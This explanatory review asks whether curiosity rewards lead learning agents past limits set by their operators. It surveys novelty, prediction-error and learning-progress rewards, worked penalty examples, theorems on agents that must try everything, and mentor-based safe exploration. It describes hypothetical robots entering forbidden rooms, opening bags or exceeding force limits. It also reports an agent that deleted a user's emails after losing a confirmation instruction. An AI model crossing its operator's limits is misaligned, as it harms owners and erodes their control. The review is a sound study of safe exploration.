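# Does curiosity lead learning agents past their operators' limits, and how can this be measured?

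## Curiosity rewards and operator limits

Curiosity-driven learning is an approach in robotics and machine learning that rewards a machine for finding things out, either in addition to or instead of completing tasks. A household robot trained this way might open cupboards and push cups around between chores, and so pick up skills for chores nobody has given it yet. If its owner has told it to stay out of the study, that becomes the room it knows least about, and probably the one where exploring would earn the most reward. Does the reward lead the robot to go in anyway? If the owner or manufacturer stops it, how much of the learning that the reward was meant to produce is lost?

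Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), who build such robots themselves, warn in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* that a robot guided by curiosity alone might go through a personal bag, damage fragile things while handling them or walk into a forbidden room. These cases are hypothetical, and home robots on sale are still some way from such behaviour. According to The Robot Report, 1X has promised "no go" zones for its humanoid NEO, but a remote human operator guides the robot as it learns unfamiliar chores. Dolejš (2026), in *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article from November, reported that NEO manages only basic housework by itself. For now the question mostly concerns laboratory robots and simulated agents.

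The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the machine and decides what it may do. A limit is a place, object, action or level of force that the operator forbids. A violation occurs whenever the machine crosses a limit, whatever the cause.

### Two kinds of reward

Most of these machines learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each moment the learning agent is in some state (for the robot, its position and what its cameras show). It takes an action, such as a motor command, and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and it learns by changing this policy to increase the expected total of future reward. An action that brings no reward can therefore still be worth taking if it leads to one that does. Turning the handle of the study door could be such an action.

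Extrinsic reward, which is reward for doing the operator's task, can on its own leave a robot with very little to learn from. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes a humanoid robot with a joystick in front of it. The joystick drives a toy crane, which can push a ball that lies out of the robot's reach. An engineer might set a reward proportional to the ball's speed. Standard algorithms begin with random movements and build on those that produce a reward, but almost every random movement of the arm misses even the joystick, so the reward stays at zero and the algorithms have nothing to build on.

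An intrinsic reward fills that gap. The agent computes it from its own learning or experience, independently of any task, so some of it is available long before the ball moves. Many systems simply add the two kinds, in the form that *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives:

$$r_t = r^{e}_t + \beta\, r^{i}_t$$

Here $r^{e}_t$ is the extrinsic reward at time $t$, $r^{i}_t$ is the intrinsic reward, and $\beta$ is the weight the designer puts on curiosity. When $\beta = 0$, the agent is rewarded only for the task. As $\beta$ grows, the weighted reward for a discovery can exceed the reward for a routine task.

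*How can we define intrinsic motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2008) distinguishes intrinsic motives from internal ones using the example of a child doing homework. A child who works to avoid a parent's punishment has an external, extrinsic motive. One who works towards a dream job has an internal motive that is still extrinsic, and only a child who enjoys the problems has an intrinsic one. By the same reasoning, a reward for keeping a robot's battery charged is not intrinsic, even though the robot computes it on board, because it depends on what a particular sensor measures. The paper defines an intrinsic reward as one that depends on comparing pieces of information with one another, regardless of what the information is about. Such a reward therefore doesn't reflect limits based on ownership or privacy, and under it the study and the broom cupboard differ only in how familiar or predictable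 their contents are.

The definition comes from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. In the 1950s, psychologists had tried to explain exploration as a drive like hunger, but exploration has no end point comparable to eating. Berlyne argued in the 1960s that exploration depends mainly on properties such as novelty, surprise and incongruity, which all involve a comparison. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber turned part of this idea into an algorithm that rewards an agent for improving its predictions. In 2004 and 2005, Andrew Barto, Satinder Singh and their colleagues explicitly connected reinforcement learning to the psychology of intrinsic motivation.

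### The main families of intrinsic reward

Oudeyer and Kaplan's typology has three classes of reward. Knowledge-based rewards compare what the robot observes with what it knew or expected. Competence-based rewards compare a goal the robot set itself with what it achieved. Morphological rewards compare signals that arrive at the same time, for example by measuring how closely several sensor channels vary together. Since morphological rewards don't depend on what the robot has learned, they matter little for the study door.

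The simplest knowledge-based reward is for novelty. If $P(e)$ is the robot's own estimate of how probable an event $e$ is, and $C$ a constant, then Oudeyer and Kaplan write it as

$$r(e) = C\,(1 - P(e))$$

Many systems measure novelty by counting instead of estimating probabilities. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of software agents that write control programs for a robot and practise tasks they invent themselves before any user assigns one. The novelty term is $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is the number of earlier attempts with a given object and skill. An untried combination scores 1, one with three earlier attempts scores 0.5, and one with ninety-nine scores 0.1.

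Prediction-error reward, or surprise, is higher the worse the robot's forecast was. With $\hat{e}$ for the predicted event and $e$ for the actual one,

$$r = C\,\lVert \hat{e} - e \rVert$$

Novelty is different from surprise. A corridor that the robot has never entered may look exactly as predicted, whereas a leaf blowing in the wind remains unpredictable however often the robot watches it. Rewarding prediction error can also affect how a robot moves. In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms on intrinsic reward alone and found that the raw reward biased them towards large movements, which change the camera image more and so produce larger errors. Where the operator has limited speed or force, that bias pushes the robot towards the limit. The team corrected it by rewarding error only where it exceeded the usual level for that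 situation and action. The robot's vision model also learned more with the corrected reward, which cut the error in reconstructing images by 14.5% against a baseline without the prediction reward, compared with 6.8% for the raw reward. So a curiosity reward can be reshaped to curb a physical excess without reducing learning, at least for a simulated arm.

Information gain is the drop in the agent's uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H = -\sum P(e)\ln P(e)$, and the reward is

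$$r = C\,(H_{t} - H_{t+1})$$

A robot that considers four events equally likely has an entropy of $\ln 4$, about 1.39. If an observation rules out two of them, the entropy halves to 0.69 and the robot receives a reward of 0.69 times $C$. It receives nothing for a rare observation that leaves the probabilities unchanged, although a novelty reward would count it. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) found that information gain produced more thorough exploration than novelty, whether the agent's model of the world was a simple table of outcomes or a neural network. However, computing entropy over a continuous space of sensor readings can be intractable.

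Learning progress is the rate at which prediction errors fall. In Schmidhuber's version the agent predicts, observes, updates its predictor and then makes the same prediction again:

$$r = E - E'$$

$E$ is the error before the update and $E'$ the error after it. Watching the wind-blown leaf now earns little reward, because the error is large both times. Both errors must concern the same situation. If a robot compared its latest error with its error from a minute earlier, regardless of what it was doing then, turning from the leaf to a blank white wall would look like great progress in understanding. Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, the system in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007), avoids this by comparing errors only within groups of similar situations.

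Competence progress applies the same idea to skills. The robot sets itself a goal $g$, tries to reach it and measures the distance $d(g)$ by which it fell short. The reward is the improvement since the last attempt:

$$r = C\,(d_{\text{last}}(g) - d_{\text{now}}(g))$$

If the robot's reach used to miss a cup by 10 centimetres and now misses by 4, the reward is 6 times $C$. The robot stops getting rewards for goals it has mastered and for goals on which it makes no progress. The playing agents of Zhang and colleagues use a cruder version of this, multiplying novelty by $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average success rate of the skills a task needs. This factor is largest when $p$ is one half and falls to zero for trivial or impossible tasks. Competence progress also solved the problem of the ball. In the experiment that Oudeyer describes, the robot chose its own goals by expected progress. While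 practising hand movements, it knocked the joystick and began to practise with that, which led it to find the crane and the ball, all in a few hours.

Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, compared 24 intrinsic rewards inside one learning system. They used each reward to gather experience without a task, then measured how well the resulting model of the world supported tasks. They sort rewards slightly differently from this report, grouping prediction error, uncertainty and learning progress as "curiosity", and this group did best overall. On a suite of simulated movement tasks, many of the rewards matched an agent trained on the task itself. In a survival game with gathering and crafting, the best reward reached 51% of a task-trained agent's performance, and plain prediction error was among the strong performers. A designer who wants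 capable robots therefore has good reason to reward prediction error, or surprise, although its effect on operator limits is among the most uncertain.

### Why anyone wants a robot that learns without a task

Much of this work belongs to developmental robotics, in which researchers build robots that acquire skills cumulatively, somewhat as children do, and use them to test theories of human development. The goal is open-ended learning, in which a robot keeps acquiring skills and knowledge without an assigned task. This is useful in practice because nobody can list in advance everything a household will ask a robot to do. Baldassarre and colleagues define the goal more precisely by imagining two phases. The robot first explores freely, guided by intrinsic reward. It then faces tasks drawn at random from everything a user might request in that environment, and its average performance on them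 measures how good the free exploration was.

On this measure, a limit reduces learning only to the extent that later tasks require something the robot could have learned nowhere else. A robot kept out of one study may lose almost nothing if the rest of the home also has doors, shelves and paper. A ban on touching anything breakable could be a serious handicap for a robot that will later have to wash glasses. Researchers have seldom faced this trade-off in laboratories, because a typical test room offers few things to learn and little to forbid. The same authors point out that in a real home there is practically no limit to what a robot can learn.

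### Four ways to set a limit

The owner's wish about the study can reach the robot in quite different forms, and they fail differently.

A barrier or filter makes a forbidden action impossible or intercepts it, whatever the policy has learned. A locked door is a physical example, and robot vacuum cleaners have a software version. Samsung's *How to Set a No-go Zone for Your Jet Bot* explains how users can mark areas, including entire rooms, for the machine to avoid. Zhang and colleagues' agents include a checker that screens each generated program for unsafe patterns. Such measures protect only what they cover, so a no-go zone around the study doesn't protect a handbag left in the hall.

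An operator can build a limit into the learning problem as a constraint. The agent then looks for the policy with the most reward among those that keep expected violations below a fixed bound, and higher reward cannot justify exceeding that bound. The standard mathematical framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process.

A penalty is a negative reward for each violation, and intrinsic reward can outweigh it. Suppose the robot loses 10 points for entering the study, but the unfamiliar room would yield half a point of weighted intrinsic reward per step for 40 steps. The visit would earn 20 points, so the policy that maximises total reward enters the room. The designer could raise the penalty, but would need to know beforehand how much intrinsic reward the room would yield. The 10-point penalty would be enough to keep the robot out once the room had become familiar, but by then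 the robot would already have been inside.

The last form is an instruction that the agent must interpret. People say things like "Stay out of the study," which doesn't specify whether the robot may reach in from the doorway for a dropped sock or point its camera through the open door. Broader instructions, such as "Don't break things," leave even more to interpretation. The purpose framework of Baldassarre and colleagues is meant to give a robot a representation of what its users want that carries over from one home to the next.

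In practice, these forms combine. For example, an owner may speak an instruction, which software turns into a zone on a map and a filter enforces. If the software misinterprets the instruction, the robot could cross the limits its owner meant while staying within the programmed ones.

### Unsanctioned exploration

A curious robot can cross a limit for reasons other than curiosity. Unsanctioned exploration occurs when an agent crosses a limit because of what it stands to learn by doing so. Researchers can test for this cause by keeping the situation the same but removing the prospect of learning, for instance by making the robot thoroughly familiar with what lies beyond the limit. If the robot would still cross, learning was not the cause.

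A robot reaching for a cup might knock over a vase that its owner had told it never to touch. This is an accident if the vase would have fallen even had the robot known everything about vases. The case is harder to classify if the arm was swinging widely because wide swings earn more prediction-error reward, as they did in the simulations of Zarifis and colleagues. If the swing exceeded a force limit set by the operator, that violation is unsanctioned exploration. The broken vase is only a by-product, since the reward came from the swing. A simple count of violations would not distinguish the excessive force from the broken vase.

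If the robot carries laundry through the off-limits study because that route is shorter, it has crossed its owner's limit, perhaps one represented in its software. But the reward for finishing quickly explains the route, and a robot that had already mapped the whole study would take it too. An agent without any intrinsic reward can fail to respect a limit in the same way while pursuing a task.

Opening the closed bag is a clear case of curiosity leading the robot past a limit, provided that the owner has ruled out opening bags. No chore requires a look inside, and the robot doesn't know what the bag contains and would leave it shut if it did. If the owner had asked for the car keys, the search might be a shortcut like the one through the study. If nobody had ever mentioned bags, the look might be unwelcome, but whether it crossed a limit would depend on how far some broader instruction about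 privacy reached. When task and curiosity both contribute, learning counts as a cause if the task reward alone would not have been enough.

Researchers disagree about how much of this behaviour to expect and what to do about it. Some argue that an agent driven by novelty will cross limits, because whatever the operator forbids stays unfamiliar. Others blame the choice of reward and argue that rewarding learning progress restrains curiosity, since the reward fades once there is nothing more to learn. Supporters of enforced limits would leave the drive as it is and contain it with filters and constraints. Others would direct curiosity from the start according to what the user wants the robot to do. They disagree about whether curiosity causes more violations than task reward alone would, and how much learning is lost by preventing them. They also disagree about whether the drive is still active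 after deployment, when many robots run on a frozen policy, a trained behaviour that no longer changes.

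## The view that a novelty drive will cross limits

The most pessimistic view of curiosity and operator limits concerns the simplest curiosity reward, which is for novelty. On this view, a robot rewarded for going where it has seldom been will eventually explore the permitted places so thoroughly that the forbidden ones offer the most reward.

One premise of this view is that an intrinsic reward, by definition, does not represent the operators' limits. For example, *Think on your feet* (2025) describes a system for teaching robots human-like gaits in which a neural network converts each state of the robot into a string of bits. The novelty reward depends only on how often that string has occurred, so it would not change if the operators ruled out some range of joint angles.

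Another assumption of the argument is that a limit preserves the novelty of whatever lies behind it. If a household robot visits the kitchen every day but stays out of the study, the kitchen's novelty wears off and the study's doesn't. The study then becomes more rewarding relative to the robot's other options, even though its own reward hasn't increased, and a robot that picks the best available option chooses by that comparison.

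### What this predicts for a simple robot

The inverse-square-root reward that Zhang and colleagues' agents use, which *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) credits to Strehl and Littman (2008), has the general form

$$r = \frac{b}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Let $N$ be the number of visits to a place, counting the upcoming one, so a first visit earns the full reward $b$. Suppose a home has one permitted room and one forbidden room, and the robot loses $c$ each time it enters the forbidden one. At every step it goes to the room whose reward is higher after any penalty.

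With $b = 1$ and $c = 0.8$, a first visit to the forbidden room is worth 0.2. Each of the first 24 visits to the permitted room is worth more than that, and the 25th is worth exactly 0.2. A 26th would be worth only 0.196, so the robot enters the forbidden room instead. It never goes back, because a second visit would be worth 0.71 minus 0.8, which is negative, while a visit to the permitted room is always worth more than zero.

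In general, the robot enters a forbidden place only while $b/\sqrt{N}$ is greater than $c$, where $N$ now counts visits to that place. This is the same as

$$N < \left(\frac{b}{c}\right)^2$$

If $c$ is at least $b$, even a first visit fails this test. The table gives the results for $b = 1$, assuming the robot chooses the permitted room when the two are equal.

| Penalty $c$ | Visits to the permitted room before the first violation | Violations in the long run |
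|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 1 |
| 1.0 | no violation | 0 |

A large enough penalty therefore keeps the agent within its limits, so the claim that a novelty drive *will* cross them is too strong. The designer can work out the penalty in advance because this reward never exceeds $b$, although prediction-error reward has no such simple ceiling.

If the penalty is too small, violations grow with the number of distinct forbidden places. If the home had ten forbidden rooms and a penalty of 0.8, the robot would make 25 visits to the permitted room and then enter all ten forbidden rooms one after another, since each would still offer 0.2 after the penalty. The designer's choice of representation determines what counts as a distinct place. If the software gives every drawer in the study its own string of bits, each drawer offers a full first-visit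 reward. The study has no novelty of its own if the software gives it the same string as the living room.

The example leaves out that most learning agents look further ahead than the next visit. The robot would weigh a single penalty on entry against all the reward it could collect beyond the door, as in the case where 40 steps of reward outweighed a 10-point penalty. A penalty at every spot in the study would only have to match the reward for a first visit to that spot. Even then, the robot might cross a forbidden hallway to reach a permitted room it had never seen, because the rewards there would outweigh the penalties for crossing.

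### How long the forbidden room stays tempting

The robot in the example breaks the rule only once because it remembers its visit. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) distinguishes global bonuses, which compare a state with everything the agent has experienced, from episodic ones, which start afresh in each episode. If an episode lasts a day and the robot makes a hundred room visits a day, an episodic version of the reward would send it into the forbidden room every day. If each episode ended after 20 visits, the robot would never go in, because the permitted room wouldn't become familiar enough. NovelD, one of the bonuses in the paper, rewards an increase in lifelong novelty from one state to the next, provided that the agent hasn't yet visited the new state in that episode. The reward therefore falls at the edge of familiar territory,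 which may be the study doorway for a robot that has kept to its limits.

An owner could also remove the novelty by showing the robot the study under supervision. In the example with a penalty of 0.8, one accompanied tour would be enough, since the next visit would be the second and no longer worth the penalty. With a penalty of 0.1, it would take 99 tours. This only helps when the owner objects to unsupervised visits. It doesn't help when the act itself is harmful, such as breaking a vase, because the robot would have to do the harm to become familiar with it.

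The square-root reward fades slowly, which makes it a good basis for learning but also keeps forbidden places attractive for longer. If the reward were $b/N$ instead, a penalty of 0.1 would allow 9 visits to each forbidden place rather than 99. But *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare et al., 2016) cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that no algorithm whose bonus fades at least as fast as $b/N$ can guarantee near-optimal behaviour within a reasonable number of mistakes.

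Designers can also limit the size of the curiosity reward. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a designer can shrink the weight on curiosity over time, and warns that a persistent bonus may bias trained policies away from the best ones. If the weight in the example fell from 1 to below 0.8 before the 26th visit, the robot would never enter the forbidden room. *CDE* (2025) trains language models with a curiosity bonus for producing text to which they assign a low probability. It caps the bonus at a set fraction of the ordinary reward, so that the model has less incentive to sacrifice the quality of its answers for novelty. A robot designer could similarly cap the curiosity reward below the penalty for a violation. Constraints go further, because they don't let the robot trade a violation for any amount of reward.

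The permitted rooms take longer to become dull when there is more in them. With eight permitted rooms instead of one, the robot in the example would make 200 permitted visits before its first violation. In *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024), Baldassarre and colleagues worry that a robot guided only by intrinsic reward might spend its time on one small part of a rich environment and never learn what its users need. Such a robot would neglect its chores, but it would have less reason to try the study while it kept finding new things in the kitchen. The pessimistic argument is therefore most convincing for a robot that has nearly exhausted a small permitted area.

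A novelty reward can also lead an agent away from learning. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) describe a machine with an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. When the machine starts, an agent can inspect it or play with its colourful display. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off the display. The display shows random digits and colours that follow a rule the agent already knows. They prove that if the agent is scored on a count-based novelty reward over 64 steps or more, every highest-scoring policy skips the inspection. The display provides more varied observations, though they reveal nothing about the alarm.

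This weakens the assumption that a novelty-driven agent will seek what it knows least about. If the study were dark and bare, a blinking toy in the hall might occupy the robot for longer, even if the study could teach it more. The robot could also cross a limit for the sake of variety and learn almost nothing. Advocates of learning progress would reply that the designer should reward improvement instead of rarity.

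### Agents that have to try everything

A mathematical result seems to make the pessimistic case much more general. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that learn in unknown environments and receive a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The environment can be anything whose probabilities a computer could calculate. It may change over time, and the agent may make mistakes that it can't undo.

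The result concerns agents that are asymptotically optimal, meaning that their performance eventually approaches the best possible. Let $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ be the future reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled so that 1 means maximal reward forever. Let $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ be the value of the best policy from the same point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1,

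$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\right] = 0$$

in every computable environment $\nu$. The weak version only requires the average gap to go to zero. Both compare the agent with the best it could do from its current position, which makes them surprisingly lenient. A robot at the bottom of a stairwell with a broken wheel is behaving optimally if nothing it could do would help.

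The theorem also depends on an assumption about the real environment, called "No Heaven". It rules out any course of action whose value approaches 1, which would mean near-maximal reward from then on. It allows occasional maximal rewards, even infinitely many.

Suppose an agent has pressed an unmarked button nine times without any benefit and never presses it again. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the tenth press and then gives maximal reward forever. The agent's experience fits both environments equally well, because it never makes the press that would tell them apart. In the imagined environment, it permanently misses a value of 1 and, by the No Heaven assumption, gets less, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. To be asymptotically optimal, it has to press a tenth time, and the same reasoning then applies to the eleventh press. Cohen and colleagues proved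 that such an agent must try every computable course of action, of any finite length, infinitely often in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

If an agent that tries everything makes $k$ separate attempts at a course of action, each with at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of causing an event, the chance that none of them causes it is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. For a 1% risk, this bound is 37% after 100 attempts and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000, and it falls to zero with infinitely many attempts. This leads to the theorem's result that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent eventually has no recurring, recognisable opportunity to cause it with more than a negligible chance. For weakly optimal agents, such opportunities may recur, but too rarely to make up a lasting share of the agent's time.

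The event in the paper's title is the agent's own destruction. If that event becomes inaccessible, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated, reasoning that any capable agent in the real world has the means to destroy itself. The event could also be the robot entering the study. Either the robot eventually goes in, or something such as a bricked-up doorway puts the study permanently out of reach. A penalty that would deter the robot in the counting example wouldn't help here, because there is always a computable environment in which the next visit leads to endless reward. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), makes an earlier version of the point, that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap because any of them might hide treasure.

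### What the theorem leaves open about curiosity

This theorem depends on requiring agents to be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Its proof doesn't use curiosity rewards. In the counting example, the robot with a penalty of 1 has a novelty reward but never enters the study. It isn't asymptotically optimal, because in some computable environment the study contains a large reward that the robot will never find.

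Cohen and colleagues discuss three agents that meet the standard. Two of them, BayesExp and Inq, explore to gain information. The third uses Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one hypothesis about the environment at random, weighted by probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. This agent has no curiosity reward, but it also ends up trying everything.

An agent that weighs the likely benefit of exploring against what it might lose can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and an uncertain one that gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards, if that time ever comes. The agent starts with a probability of one half that this time never comes, and it discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9. Trying the uncertain action at the start has an expected value of about 0.59, more than the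 safe action's 0.5. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to at least 102/103. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent stays with the safe action. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and so accepted a small chance of missing out forever.

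The theorem also gives no time frame, so an event that must happen eventually may still be extremely unlikely during the ten years that someone owns a robot. For household robots, the result is a reason for designers to avoid one very ambitious goal, but only weak evidence about what a modest novelty bonus would do.

Researchers usually justify exploration by assuming that the agent can recover from any state. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) pointed out that methods which simply favour rarely visited states rely on this assumption, and that most physical systems would break before they had explored much. A guarantee that depends on recovery is of little use to an operator who set limits because some damage is permanent.

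### Leaving exploration to a mentor

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee usually takes the actions it expects to bring the most reward, but with some probability it lets the mentor choose the next action and observes. That probability depends on how much Mentee expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's behavior, so curiosity determines when Mentee asks for help.

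They proved that if Mentee gives little weight to the very distant future, its probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero, and in the limit it does at least as well as the mentor would. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, and Mentee may surpass them. In a home, the owner, as mentor, might steer the robot through the rooms it may use and never open the study door.

The team tested Mentee in a simulated 10-by-10 grid containing walls, traps and dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one lost 30 in reward at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than BayesExp, Inq, the Thompson sampling agent and the mentor itself, while deferring to the mentor on only 6.7% of steps.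 The three agents that explored for themselves kept exploring until they fell into traps.

The comparison somewhat favored Mentee, because its mentor had a complete map of the dangers and the competing agents had no map. It shows that a little expert guidance can replace a lot of risky exploration, at least in a small grid. It didn't test whether curiosity causes violations, because the traps were the only limit and falling into one greatly reduced an agent's own reward.

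Mentee's designers acknowledge that it isn't guaranteed to be safe overall. It explores as safely as its mentor, but while pursuing reward it could generalise badly from what it has seen, with disastrous results. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), by Cohen and Hutter, addresses this by making the agent pessimistic about the results of its actions. If it is pessimistic enough, it will very probably avoid causing any event of a given kind that has never happened before, while still performing at least as well as its mentor. Entering the study would be such an event for a robot that nobody has ever taken there. This approach is almost the opposite of a novelty drive, and it doesn't require a definition of what is bad. However, Cohen and Hutter have no practical algorithm for a powerful agent like this, and a robot that avoided everything unprecedented would presumably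 miss much harmless learning too.

Later research examined how much help such an agent needs. An untried action could turn out very well or do irreversible harm, and the agent has no way of telling which. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that in general an algorithm must either consult its mentor constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. An algorithm can avoid both if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn.

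Building on this, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, designed an agent that asks a mentor for help whenever its situation is too unlike those in which it has seen the mentor act. They rejected asymptotic optimality as a goal because an agent can meet it even after ruining its own prospects. Their agent is instead judged against a mentor who starts from the same place, so an early disaster permanently lowers its relative performance. They proved that the agent's average shortfall per step and its rate of asking for help both go to zero over time, even though some errors are permanent.

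The guarantee comes at a high price. Over $T$ steps, in a world whose states need $n$ numbers to describe, the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

For a million steps and $n = 1$, that is about 32,000 questions, leaving aside constant factors. For $n = 10$ it is more than 530,000, so the agent might ask a question every other step, and a camera image contains far more than ten numbers. The agent must also judge perfectly how similar two situations are. Mentors offer a convincing answer to the theorem, but Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

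### Creativity and control

The broader version of the pessimistic argument concerns open-ended search, in which a system keeps producing new behaviours or designs without a fixed target, as biological evolution does. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that such a system's creativity is in basic tension with its designer's control.

They attribute much of the difficulty to indirectness. In ordinary machine learning, a designer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the designer creates conditions that might lead to something useful and waits for the result. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, and one of the results was human intelligence. But people developed their own desires, and some use birth control to avoid the reproduction that evolution rewarded. If a search for novelty produces agents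 that can learn, their goals could similarly diverge from the incentives that produced them.

To illustrate the dilemma, Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies that want to develop a particular technology. One lets scientists study whatever they like and share everything, so it makes rapid progress but may also discover and spread new weapons. The other has a central agency that controls what scientists work on and whom they tell, and it may never get the technology. The comparison is useful because it shows how control can prevent discoveries, but it doesn't establish how large that loss would be or whether a few narrow bans would cause much of it. The first society could presumably ban research on nerve gas without holding back its astronomy.

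Ecoffet and colleagues' evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in 30 generations, which suggests that people can shape the products of an open-ended process quite quickly. But the cane toads that people released in Australia did great damage and didn't solve the problem they were meant to solve. The researchers offer few confident recommendations and leave open whether anyone can resolve the tension. One of their suggestions is to run a search for a while, split it into copies with different random seeds, and measure how far the copies diverge, which would at least show how predictable the results are.

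*Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025) restates the tension for agents built on language models. It stresses that both the agent and its environment change, so a rule that worked earlier may stop working. This could happen with a household robot even if its owner's wishes stay the same. A rule that the robot's wheels must not enter the study is adequate until the robot learns to reach in with a broom handle.

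Sheth and colleagues propose a trilemma between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two makes the third worse. Their reasoning rests partly on their definition of an open-ended system as one whose later results are always harder to predict than its earlier ones, for an observer who has stopped learning. They infer that nobody can be sure in advance that later results will be safe. This is reasonable where the results themselves are dangerous, such as a recipe for a pathogen. But unpredictable behaviour can still respect a limit. Chess players keep producing games that nobody foresaw while following the rules, and a robot with a list of forbidden rooms can behave in more novel ways without entering those rooms more often.

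The incidents cited for this view don't settle the matter either. In one, an agent running on the OpenClaw software deleted a user's emails while pursuing its assigned task, because it had lost an instruction to ask for confirmation first. This memory failure is a good reason to worry about agents that work for long periods, but it isn't an example of curiosity leading an agent past a limit.

Some researchers who want to build open-ended systems are more hopeful. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) describe open-ended search as a very aggressive form of exploration. If so, methods that reinforcement learning researchers have developed for risky exploration may carry over. They mention safe exploration, which restricts what an agent may try while it learns, and impact regularisation, which discourages large side effects.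 However, they think researchers still don't know how to direct an open-ended system towards a goal without ending its open-endedness.

The hope seems better founded for a robot's physical limits than for open-ended research, because an engineer can usually specify a forbidden room or a maximum force before the robot starts exploring. Ecoffet and colleagues had already proposed a benchmark that would test this hope by requiring a search algorithm to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that drives the robot into a wall. The algorithm would need to predict which untried behaviours end in a crash, and it would have the least relevant experience for the most novel ones.

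## The view that learning progress keeps curiosity in check

Designers can avoid some of the problems with rewarding novelty by rewarding learning progress instead. A household robot trained this way gets no reward in a kitchen it already understands, and almost none for watching leaves blow in the wind, because it can barely improve at predicting their movement. On this view, curiosity leads agents past their limits when designers reward the wrong quantity, and an agent that seeks progress will lose interest in most forbidden things without intervention.

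### The noisy-television problem

The case for learning progress begins with a flaw in prediction-error reward. Suppose a robot earns a reward for every wrong prediction and comes across a television showing static. It can't predict the next pattern of dots, and more watching wouldn't help, so it keeps earning the reward for as long as it stays. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem.

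Oudeyer and colleagues described the same problem in 2007 with examples other than the television. They argued that a robot that seeks its largest errors will get stuck on white noise or on events whose causes it can't sense. For example, a robot might keep running fast into a wall because it can't predict how it will bounce. The laws of mechanics determine the bounce, but predicting it would require perfect knowledge of the robot's body and the wall. They point out that such behaviour leads to no development and can be dangerous. If an operator had set a speed limit, this robot could keep breaking it, because its prediction errors would stay large.

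When a robot is rewarded for learning progress, the reward for crashing falls close to zero once repeated crashes show that its forecasts aren't improving. The robot still has to crash a few times to find this out.

### How Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity works

Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC) implements the idea as a loop that the robot repeats with every action. A predictor uses the robot's current sensor readings and the settings of an action, such as the angle and strength of a push, to forecast the next sensor readings. The robot then acts, compares the forecast with the result and stores the experience.

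At first, all these experiences belong to a single region. When a region has collected a set number of them, such as 250, the robot splits it in two along one variable, for example by separating pushes above a certain strength from weaker ones. It picks the split that makes the outcomes within each half as similar as possible, so pushes that topple a cup can end up in a different region from pushes that don't, although nobody has told the robot about the difference. Each region has its own predictor, which learns only from that region's experiences.

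Each region also has its own list of squared prediction errors. To measure progress, the robot averages roughly the last 25 errors in the region and compares the result with the same average 15 steps earlier, counting only steps that fell in that region:

$$L = \bar{e}_{\text{earlier}} - \bar{e}_{\text{now}}$$

If the average error falls from 0.30 to 0.20, the learning progress $L$ is 0.10. Without the averaging, one lucky forecast could look like learning.

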